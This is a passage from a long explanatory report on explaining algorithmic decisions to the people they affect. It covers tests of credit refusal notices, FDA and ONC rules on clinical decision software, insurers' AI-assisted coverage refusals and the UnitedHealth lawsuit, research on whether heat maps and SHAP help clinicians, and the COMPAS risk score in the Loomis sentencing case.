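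The two papers agree that one counterfactual chosen by the lender is not enough, and that people should see their data and be able to query the model. Yaojun's diagnosis is also a good example of neglected overriding evidence. The papers disagree about how much a flaw in the model's treatment of cases close to the person's proves. Huang and Grote think that a faulty local pattern is itself evidence that the model may be wrong about Yaojun, while Freiesleben and colleagues consider it very weak evidence. Both can be right for different purposes, since evidence far too weak to overturn a refusal may be enough reason for someone to spend ten minutes reading the file.

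Freiesleben and colleagues leave discrimination aside, and their theorems don't weaken the case for using counterfactuals in discrimination claims. A refused applicant who shows that the model would have approved her if she had been white doesn't need to prove that she would have repaid. Her complaint is that her race affected the result, and the counterfactual shows that it did in her case.

### How to test a notice before using it

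The FCA has no rule specifically about explaining AI. Its Consumer Duty does require firms, where appropriate, to test whether their communications support good outcomes. Its experiment is a useful template, with some changes:

1. **Build cases with known answers.** Start from real past applications with identifying details removed. Include several correct refusals, some of them close calls, so that a notice can't score well by making everyone complain. Then add errors of different kinds: a false record, a relevant fact that the model ignored, a refusal that depends on a protected characteristic. For each false record, check that correcting it reverses the decision.
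2. **Compare notices.** Randomly assign people to the current notice, the proposed one and one that gives the decision without reasons. Use the exact wording and layout that customers will receive. Recruit people like the actual applicants, including some who find official letters difficult.
3. **Ask what they would do.** Do they accept the decision or challenge it? If they challenge it, have them write down what is wrong and what evidence they would send before showing them any list of reasons. Add a few questions that the notice can't answer, with "cannot tell from this notice" as an option.
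4. **Score each type of error separately.** Count the people who both challenge a wrong decision and identify the problem, and subtract nothing for low confidence. Report challenges to correct refusals alongside. An average over all cases would have hidden the FCA's most important result.
5. **Send the challenges to the appeals team.** Mix them with ordinary appeals, without saying which are which, and see how many wrong decisions the staff reverse. If people find the errors but the appeals fail, rewriting the notice won't help. Lawyers can also review the notice, as in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), which asks experts whether an explanation lets an applicant exercise the right to contest.

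The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two notices with success rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, each group needs roughly

$$n\approx 7.85\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 385 per group. The FCA wanted to detect five points and made three comparisons with the control, so it needed 2,215. A small lender that can't afford either can still sit down with ten applicants and a notice that contains a false record, and watch how many of them find it.

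## What must be explained in medicine, and to whom

In medicine, most rules on explaining a model serve the clinician who uses it, whereas a refused borrower gets her explanation directly from the lender. The patient may never learn that the clinician used a model. A patient does have a right to reasons when her insurer refuses to pay for care. Those reasons must concern her condition and coverage, and a model's output may not describe either.

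### Clinicians: the condition for avoiding device regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, and the developer may need the agency's permission to sell it. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, exempt software must meet four conditions:

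1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

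The independent-review condition is more a strong incentive to explain than a duty, because a developer can ignore it and sell its product as a device. Software that fails another condition is still a device, however well it explains its output. This applies to a program that analyses X-rays, even if it shows exactly which part of the image mattered, and to one that makes its recommendations to patients.

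The FDA explains how it reads the conditions in non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To make independent review possible, it recommends that developers provide:

- the intended use, users and patients;
- the inputs, with their relevance and the data quality they require;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies;
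- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

A developer can write most of this once, because it describes the system and how well it works. Only the facts about the patient change from case to case. The FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to their patient, for example by matching the patient's record to the criteria in a guideline.

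One of the FDA's examples shows how much disclosure it expects. A program reads a woman's medical record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and reports a summary of its performance. The decision isn't urgent, and the clinician has the time and training to assess the evidence. The FDA would still regulate the program as a device because the developer doesn't adequately disclose which information the program considers, or describe the training cases well enough for clinicians to judge whether the results apply to their patients. The clinician also can't see the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". A feature attribution could supply those variables, but not the other missing information.

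Elsewhere, the FDA looks for evidence that clinicians can check themselves. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs can qualify if it identifies the studies behind the ranking and those that best match the patient. An attribution showing that the patient's diagnosis contributed most to a drug's rank would not replace these studies.

An explanation is also useless to a clinician who has no time to read it. The FDA therefore treats software for urgent decisions as a medical device. One example is a program that raises an alarm when it detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which increases when people have to act quickly.

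### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a small correction on 29 January. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call it unusual for the agency to make such changes without seeking public comment. They quote the FDA commissioner's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

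For predictive models, the main change concerns software that gives a single answer. The FDA says such software fails the third condition because it provides a specific output instead of options. But the agency will no longer enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Officials confirmed at a town hall in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that this policy can cover a single risk score. It could apply to a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not to one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, because the clinician would have too little time to consider the basis of the prediction.

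Vendors of risk scores can now avoid device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis of the score, so this condition matters more to them. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA kept its earlier recommendations on independent review and put more weight on usability, advising developers to show the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader. Software built on a large language model can also qualify for the exemption.

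The FDA may ask for usability tests if it doubts that a product meets the condition, but officials at the town hall had no specific advice on what those tests should involve. Developers therefore have wide freedom to decide whether their own explanations are good enough. Only trials with clinicians can show whether the explanations help them notice bad recommendations.

### Clinicians and hospitals: information about the tool

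*Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, published jointly by the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts in June 2024, sets out voluntary principles for machine-learning software that remains a device. The FDA's announcement, *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, lists patients, insurers and health care providers among those who should receive information that could affect risks and outcomes. The regulators want manufacturers to describe a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic where available. A manufacturer can therefore follow the principles with a model that nobody can explain, as long as it describes the model's use and performance well.

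A binding federal rule covers predictive tools in electronic health records, but it is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies records software. Certified products support care in more than 96% of US hospitals, according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*. Since January 2025, the rule has required developers of certified products that offer predictive tools, such as readmission risk scores, to give users 31 "source attributes". These include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known limits, the data it learned from and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The attributes describe the system and its performance but do not explain a prediction about an individual patient.

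In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria. Its final rule of October 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), removed only 14, but *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it did drop the source attributes, also known as AI model cards. The rule takes effect on 27 December 2026, except for a few provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027.

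Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change. Few clinicians are likely to have opened a list of 31 items while treating someone. The list was probably more useful to the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, and they will now have to ask for the same information in their contracts. Non-binding guidance still recommends that developers relying on the FDA exemption provide much of it.

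### Plan members: reasons for refusing coverage

Health insurers use models to help decide which care to pay for. If an insurer refuses to pay, the member's right to an explanation depends on her plan. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) governs most private employers' plans. Federal Medicare rules govern Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide public health coverage, mainly to people over 65. States regulate many other plans. California's SB 1120, an early law on AI in coverage review, took effect in January 2025. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have also passed limits on AI in coverage review.

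| Plan | What the refusal must contain | Who decides, and on what basis |
|---|---|---|
| Employer plan under ERISA | Specific reasons, the plan terms behind them and how to appeal. If the insurer finds the care medically unnecessary, it must also explain its clinical judgement, or offer to do so free of charge | On appeal of a medical judgement, the plan must consult a suitably trained professional |
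| Medicare Advantage | Specific reasons in understandable language, and how to appeal | A physician or other suitable professional must review a refusal on medical grounds, considering the member's history, her doctor's recommendations and clinical notes |
| Plan under California law | A clear explanation of the reasons, the criteria used and the clinical grounds | Only a licensed professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and an AI tool may not rely solely on group data |

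All three require a reason in one case. California also requires insurers to review their tools' performance periodically and let regulators inspect the tools. State laws generally don't bind Medicare Advantage plans or employers that pay their workers' claims themselves.

An accurate explanation of a model's prediction may not justify refusing coverage. Suppose a woman with a broken hip is recovering in a nursing facility. A model predicts that she will need 17 days there, and her Medicare Advantage insurer stops paying on day 17. A feature attribution shows that her age, her diagnosis and living with her husband shortened the prediction. But her coverage depends on whether she still needs skilled care every day. To end it, the insurer needs evidence that she no longer does, such as a physiotherapist's note that she can now walk and climb stairs unaided. In 2024 the agency that runs Medicare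 told insurers that they may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not end coverage on the prediction alone.

An insurer must justify a refusal by applying the terms of coverage to the member's condition, but it needn't name the factors its model scored. It could therefore follow the model and find a clinical justification afterwards, and the member couldn't tell from the notice. Under US credit law, by contrast, a lender must name the factors its model scored but needn't justify them.

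Under ERISA, members of employer plans can check by requesting free copies of the documents that the plan considered or generated in making its decision. A model's output about the member seems to be such a document, even if the reviewer says it played no part.

### What the UnitedHealth lawsuit has decided

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023, arose from the suspicion that a model made the real decision. Members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans allege that the company used a program called nH Predict to refuse them care after hospital stays, overriding their doctors. They also allege a 90% error rate, which they infer from how often appeals succeed. Few members appeal, and those who do may have stronger cases, so this figure doesn't show how often the program is wrong overall.

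Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that in February 2025 the court dismissed several claims, including those under state statutes, but allowed claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith. The members rely on plan materials stating that clinicians would make coverage decisions. Federal Medicare law overrides many state-law claims, but DLA Piper (2025) explains that the court allowed these to proceed by separating the refusals themselves from the question of whether UnitedHealth's use of AI broke its promise.

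In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted part of the members' request for internal documents and gave UnitedHealth 21 days to produce them, according to Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026). HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) reports that the order covers how the algorithm works, its development goals and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' judgement. The promise in the plan materials was again decisive. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) says the court allowed the discovery because the allegations were about whether the insurer had kept its contractual promises.

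The court hasn't yet decided whether UnitedHealth kept them. In August the parties were arguing over a new defence based on filed insurance rates. The members objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for adding it had passed more than a year earlier. UnitedHealth filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) on 4 September.

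The case has shown that members can obtain an insurer's records about a model, but it has not established what a refusal notice must disclose about one. Other members may find the same approach hard to use, because it depends on the insurer having promised that clinicians would decide.

### Users of medical devices in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to supply instructions for use. Under Annex I, these must include the device's purpose, its intended users and patients, its performance characteristics and its remaining risks. Where relevant, they must also state the expected clinical benefits and give professionals the information they need to judge whether the device is suitable. The instructions therefore provide information about the system and evidence of its performance, but they don't have to explain its output for any particular patient.

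From 2 August 2028, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including instructions on how to interpret the output, will apply to medical devices that an outside body has to assess before sale. These include most diagnostic software. The exemption for systems already on the market also covers devices. The Act's right to an explanation of a decision won't help most patients, because it applies only to systems listed in Annex III, which includes emergency triage but not diagnostic software in general.

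### Where a feature attribution could help

| Rule | Recipient | What it requires | Use of a feature attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA independent-review condition | Clinician | Information about the system, evidence of performance and the basis for one recommendation | Can show the key variables |
| Joint device principles (voluntary) | Clinicians, patients, insurers and others | Information about the system and evidence of performance | Can illustrate the logic |
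| ONC source attributes (ending) | Users of certified records software | Information about the system and evidence of performance | None |
| Refusals under ERISA, Medicare Advantage and California rules | Plan member | A reason in one case | Can't replace the clinical reason |
| California's oversight of AI tools | Regulator | Information about the system and evidence of performance | Can help to detect reliance on group data |
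| EU device instructions | Users of the device | Information about the system and evidence of performance | None |
| AI Act duties for devices | Hospitals and other users | Information about the system, evidence of performance and help with interpreting output | Can help to interpret an output |

In coverage disputes, an attribution may be more useful to the member than to the insurer. If it showed that a prediction depended almost entirely on her age and diagnosis, it would support a complaint that the insurer had ignored her clinical notes.

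Attributions are best used to meet the FDA exemption, because the clinician has to see what drove a recommendation. Suppose a patient has a high readmission score, and the attribution lists four earlier admissions and a missing weight measurement. The clinician can check the admissions and weigh the patient. However, the developer has to make sure the list is faithful, because a clinician can't use a wrong list to review the real basis of the recommendation.

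The usefulness of an attribution also depends on which patients it uses as the reference. In one example that the FDA accepts, software for people with chronic lung disease compares a patient's daily steps with those of people of similar age and disease severity, and flags days with missing data. An attribution computed against the same group would fit well into that display. If the developer used the average hospital patient instead, the attribution might mainly show that the patient has lung disease, which the clinician already knows.

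## Testing whether explanations help clinicians

The FDA's independent-review condition depends on clinicians being able to judge whether a recommendation is sound when they see its basis. The explanation must therefore be faithful to the model, and the clinician must notice when the model's basis is bad. Researchers have tested both requirements, mostly with medical images, where the usual explanation is a heat map, or saliency map. This is a feature attribution that colours each part of an image by how much it influenced the output.

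Some heat-map methods are model-agnostic, such as occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes. Grad-CAM, the most popular method, is not model-agnostic, because it uses values from inside the neural network. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and 20 of them used Grad-CAM. Both kinds of method show clinicians much the same coloured picture, so these studies are still useful evidence about attributions in general.

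### Does the heat map depend on the model?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heat map after each layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so the heat map should change. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its heat maps should differ from those of a network that learned the true labels.

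Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed both tests. The plain gradient measures how the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their heat maps stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network was random, and looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model. On a scan, such an outline would follow the patient's organs and look sensible to a doctor, but contain no information about why the model made its diagnosis.

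Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, its map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's shape. However, the signs were scrambled, so the map no longer showed which pixels counted for the prediction and which against it. A display that shows only the strength of each pixel's influence would hide this.

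These tests can rule a method out, but passing them shows only that the heat map depends on the model, not that it is accurate.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, checked whether heat maps point to the right part of an X-ray. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs, to provide the correct answers. A separate group of radiologists then outlined the same findings as a human benchmark. The researchers compared seven heat map methods with the correct outlines in two ways:

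- **Overlap.** Divide the area that both outlines cover by the area that at least one of them covers. Identical outlines score 1.
- **Hit rate.** Count how often the hottest point of the heat map falls inside the correct outline.

Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods overall, but its overlap was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% lower. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower, and generally did poorly on small or irregular findings. Its overlap was higher than the radiologists' on two of the ten findings.

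The model could be right even when its heat map highlighted the wrong place. It scored 0.969 at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the hottest point on the map fell on a device only 35.7% of the time.

Saporta and colleagues say that they can't tell whether such misses come from the model or the heat map. The heat map may misrepresent what the model used, or it may correctly show that the model used something else. A faithful heat map of a bad model should fail this test. The comparison therefore measures whether a heat map matches medical knowledge, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

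*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) tested faithfulness more directly, by keeping only the parts of a chest X-ray that a heat map ranked highest and recording the model's prediction score. Grad-CAM, which had passed the sanity checks and come closest to the radiologists, scored 0.594, below the 0.683 for parts chosen at random. The best method scored 0.735. The researchers thought Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused than its score suggests, and they advise caution with the measure. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still lists instability, inconsistency between methods and limited faithfulness among the main problems.

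### Attributions on patient records

Attributions on patient records are easier to read than attributions on images, because a blood glucose reading has a clear meaning and a pixel by itself has none. A clinician who sees a highlighted kidney can't know whether the model recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that an attribution naming a patient's glucose and body mass index may be enough for a clinician to consider whether the output makes sense.

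But an attribution can be easy to read and still be unfaithful to the model. Some versions of SHAP give credit to inputs that a model ignores, as Sundararajan and Najmi found with a diabetes model. Bordt and colleagues in effect ran Adebayo and colleagues' second test on breast cancer records, and SHAP did badly.

Recent studies of attributions on patient records often ask clinicians only whether the result looks right. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) reports interviews with heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff, many of whom liked SHAP because it agreed with their experience. One was pleased that SHAP ranked a blood marker of heart failure first, as the clinician would have guessed. Another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value is.

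In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026), five clinicians rated SHAP explanations favourably, but the researchers warn that the rankings might change with a different sample of patients and that the ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit. Clinicians find an explanation reassuring when it matches their expectations, even if it doesn't describe the model accurately.

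### A trial with a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran the best-known test of whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model, and published it in *JAMA* in December 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each used an online survey to assess nine patients with acute respiratory failure between April 2022 and January 2023. They saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

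The first two cases included no model predictions, so that the researchers could measure each clinician's unaided accuracy. The next six included a model's predictions, and the last included advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the team had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted features irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density, which is a sign of age.

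| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no model, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73% | |
| Standard model, predictions only | 76% | +2.9 |
| Standard model, predictions and heat maps | 77% | +4.4 |
| Biased model, predictions only | 62% | −11.3 |
| Biased model, predictions and heat maps | 64% | −9.1 |

Heat maps recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they used the biased models, but McKnight's Senior Living reports that this difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell mainly because clinicians diagnosed conditions that the patient didn't have.

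This is strong evidence against relying on heat maps as a safeguard, because the researchers had made the clues obvious. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice when a model relied on the wrong part of the X-ray and to ignore its advice. The clinicians may not have understood what a heat map over the bones implied. They were younger than average and did the task in an online survey. They were also not radiologists, who might have read the heat maps better. But a device that works only if its users are unusually good at reading heat maps would still be risky in an ordinary hospital ward.

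### Explanations written by a language model

Newer tools can explain a prediction in sentences. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared four ways of presenting a model's diagnosis of a skin photograph:

1. the prediction with the model's confidence;
2. the same with a Grad-CAM heat map;
3. the same with similar images that had the predicted diagnosis;
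4. the same with a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023.

The written explanation may not reflect how the diagnosis was reached, because one model made the diagnosis and GPT-4V produced reasons for it afterwards. When the first model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole in terms of the standard warning signs of melanoma. It rarely invented features, but it often cited signs that were faint or only partly present.

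In one experiment, 623 members of the public had to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The model was right about ten and wrong about two. The table shows how each format changed people's accuracy, in percentage points:

| Format | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
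| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation had the best overall result and did the most damage when the model was wrong. It made people more likely to follow the model in either case. The overall figure therefore depends on how often the model is right. If *a* is that share, *G* the gain when it is right and *L* the loss when it is wrong, then

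$$\text{overall change}=a\,G-(1-a)\,L$$

With *a* = 10/12, the written explanation gives a gain of 7.7 points in accuracy. If the effects stayed the same but the model were right only half the time, accuracy would fall by 3.9 points with the written explanation and by 3.0 with the prediction alone. The written explanation beats the prediction alone only if the model is right more than about 58% of the time. A single accuracy figure from a trial can therefore make an explanation look helpful when it only makes people more likely to follow a model that is usually right.

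The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task: naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph. Without help, their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time, and the model's advice raised that by 21.5 points. Digital Health Insights reports an improvement of 25.8% with the prediction alone and 17.7% with the written explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant.

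Xu and colleagues conclude that experienced physicians resisted the model's errors better than the public did. But the physicians' unaided accuracy was only 11.5%, so bad advice could not have lowered it much. The two experiments also used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of medical training.

When the model was wrong, people in both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. Asking clinicians to record a diagnosis first is an easy precaution that works without any explanation.

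### Accuracy, trust and reliance on wrong advice

Ud Din and colleagues' review of imaging studies separates outcomes that researchers often run together. It counts only studies that measured the outcome explicitly:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

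The 23 positive results on decisions are weaker evidence than they look. One comes from a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The predictions produced nearly all of the improvement, and adding heat maps made no statistically significant difference, but the study still counts as a positive result for explanations. Most of the studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

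The neurosurgeon study was one of those eight. In another, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps during real work and didn't change their diagnoses. A third gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations about breast cancer cases. The extra detail made the explanations harder to understand, had no effect on trust and lowered diagnostic performance.

Trust is a poor substitute for the other outcomes, because more trust is good only if the model is reliable. In one study in the review, clinicians comparing several methods preferred SHAP in 58% of cases, and they followed the model's advice in 86% of the cases where the researchers had deliberately made it wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found that explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone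 ones. But explanations sometimes made clinicians more willing to accept incorrect advice, and clinicians often couldn't tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

Many trials have designs that can't detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) gave participants only correct advice, as its authors acknowledge, so an explanation that persuaded everyone to agree with the model would have done very well.

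*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles on classification tasks in many fields, not just medicine, provides the best estimate of the average effect. It measured effects as standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups' average performance by how much individuals vary. A model with explanations improved performance by 0.52 compared with no help at all, but by only 0.09 compared with the same kind of model without explanations. If performance follows a bell curve, a gain of 0.09 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

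Even that may be too high. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in the most reliable studies, where it was no longer statistically significant. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, but the differences between explanation types were not statistically significant.

Some explanations appear to help, even though the average effect is near zero. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports better accuracy with explanations that use dermatologists' terms. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, the two studies that found protection against wrong advice both used explanations designed for that purpose. One design slowed the clinician's decision, and the other presented contrasting explanations. This suggests that protection comes from making clinicians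 consider alternatives, which an ordinary attribution doesn't do.

### Validation or explanation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that thorough validation matters more than explaining individual predictions. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, clinicians often can't judge whether an explanation of one case is sensible, and rely on unsupported intuition instead. Explanations are more useful for studying a model's general behaviour. In a talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using them to audit systems for flaws and biases.

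In the Michigan trial, hundreds of clinicians failed to see from heat maps that a model was biased towards misdiagnosing older patients. A developer could have found the problem before anyone used the model by measuring its accuracy separately for patients aged 80 and over.

Cinà and colleagues published a reply, in which they accept many of the criticisms but think that none is a reason to give up on explanations. Their main points are:

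- **The choice is a false one.** Regulators already expect thorough evaluation, and a developer can also provide explanations.
- **Patient records differ from images.** An attribution may show that a model treated a laboratory result as harmless when the clinician finds it worrying, which is a good reason to distrust that prediction.
- **Explanations save time.** A developer can discard a medically implausible model before starting an expensive trial.
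- **Users need to know how complex tools fail.** Critics point out that doctors prescribe drugs without knowing how they work. Cinà and colleagues compare models with X-ray machines instead, which only trained people may operate.

The third point is the strongest, as the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective shows. The pattern was real in the hospitals' records, so validation on those records would have confirmed it. Doctors recognised the danger only because they could see what the model had learned. But this was an explanation of the whole model, a kind that Ghassemi and colleagues also consider useful.

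The second point, about individual patients, is where the two sides really disagree. It is plausible, but Cinà and colleagues support it with examples of what a clinician could do rather than trials showing that clinicians do it. Until someone runs such trials, a hospital has more reason to trust a model that performs well on the hospital's own patients than one that explains each prediction convincingly.

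### What an attribution adds to independent review

The largest clinical trials tested software that analyses medical images, which can't qualify for the FDA's exemption, so they are only indirect evidence about the exemption's independent-review condition. The programs that can qualify mostly work on patient records, where there is much less evidence about clinicians' decisions.

When a model's input is a patient record, an attribution gives the clinician a short list of facts to verify. In the FCA's experiment with credit applicants, a list of the main factors helped people identify wrong data, which suggests that such a list is useful. A clinician is better placed than most applicants to check the data, because she can examine the patient.

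Recognising that the model has used correct data badly is harder. The same list of factors made credit applicants worse at spotting flawed logic, and the Michigan heat maps didn't stop clinicians from being misled by a model whose predictions had an absurd basis. An attribution also omits information the model didn't use, such as a symptom recorded only in the free-text notes. An attribution is therefore only a small part of what a clinician needs to review a recommendation, and a developer shouldn't offer it as proof that independent review is possible.

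A developer could test whether explanations help clinicians by planting several kinds of error in a randomised trial, much as a lender can test a notice. Clinicians would record their own decision, then see a recommendation with or without its explanation.

Another group of clinicians should receive false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes one way to make them. The researchers randomly reassigned the contributions among a patient's features, had experts check that the result didn't describe a rare but plausible case, and showed it to doctors without telling them it was false. If clinicians make the same decisions with false explanations as with real ones, they are not using the explanations in their review.

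## Explaining risk scores and forensic software in criminal cases

Unlike a clinician, who can check a model's output by examining the patient, a defendant who doubts a risk score or a DNA match has to persuade a judge, usually without being able to run the software. In the United States, defendants mostly rely on protections older than these tools: the constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information, the rules on what prosecutors must disclose before trial, and the rules on what evidence a jury may hear. Each protection gives defendants access to some information, but seldom to an explanation of their individual result.

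### What Eric Loomis asked for

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe designed to help corrections staff supervise and treat offenders. COMPAS rates the risk of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, each from one to ten, and Loomis scored high on all three. The judge cited the scores, Loomis's record and the seriousness of the crime when ruling out probation, and imposed consecutive sentences of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement.

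Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He had seen his scores, but Northpointe treated the weights and the calculation behind them as trade secrets. He argued that he couldn't check whether the scores were accurate without that information. His expert witness said the sentencing judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's claim without a dissent. Earlier cases had protected defendants from secret reports that only the judge could read, but Loomis had the same report as his judge. He could check the 21 questions and answers it listed, such as his 12 previous arrests, and argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong.

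So Loomis could see the inputs and the score but not how the tool calculated one from the other. He could find a false answer but not show how much it changed the score. It is hard to see how he could have disputed the score if his answers were correct but the tool had weighted them badly.

The justices did restrict how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether he can safely live under supervision. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

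- the developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold the weights and the calculation;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating;
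- the developer intended it for corrections decisions, not sentencing.

These warnings are about the system, so they are the same for every defendant. A judge can learn from them to be cautious about a score of eight, but not whether one defendant's eight deserves more or less caution than another's.

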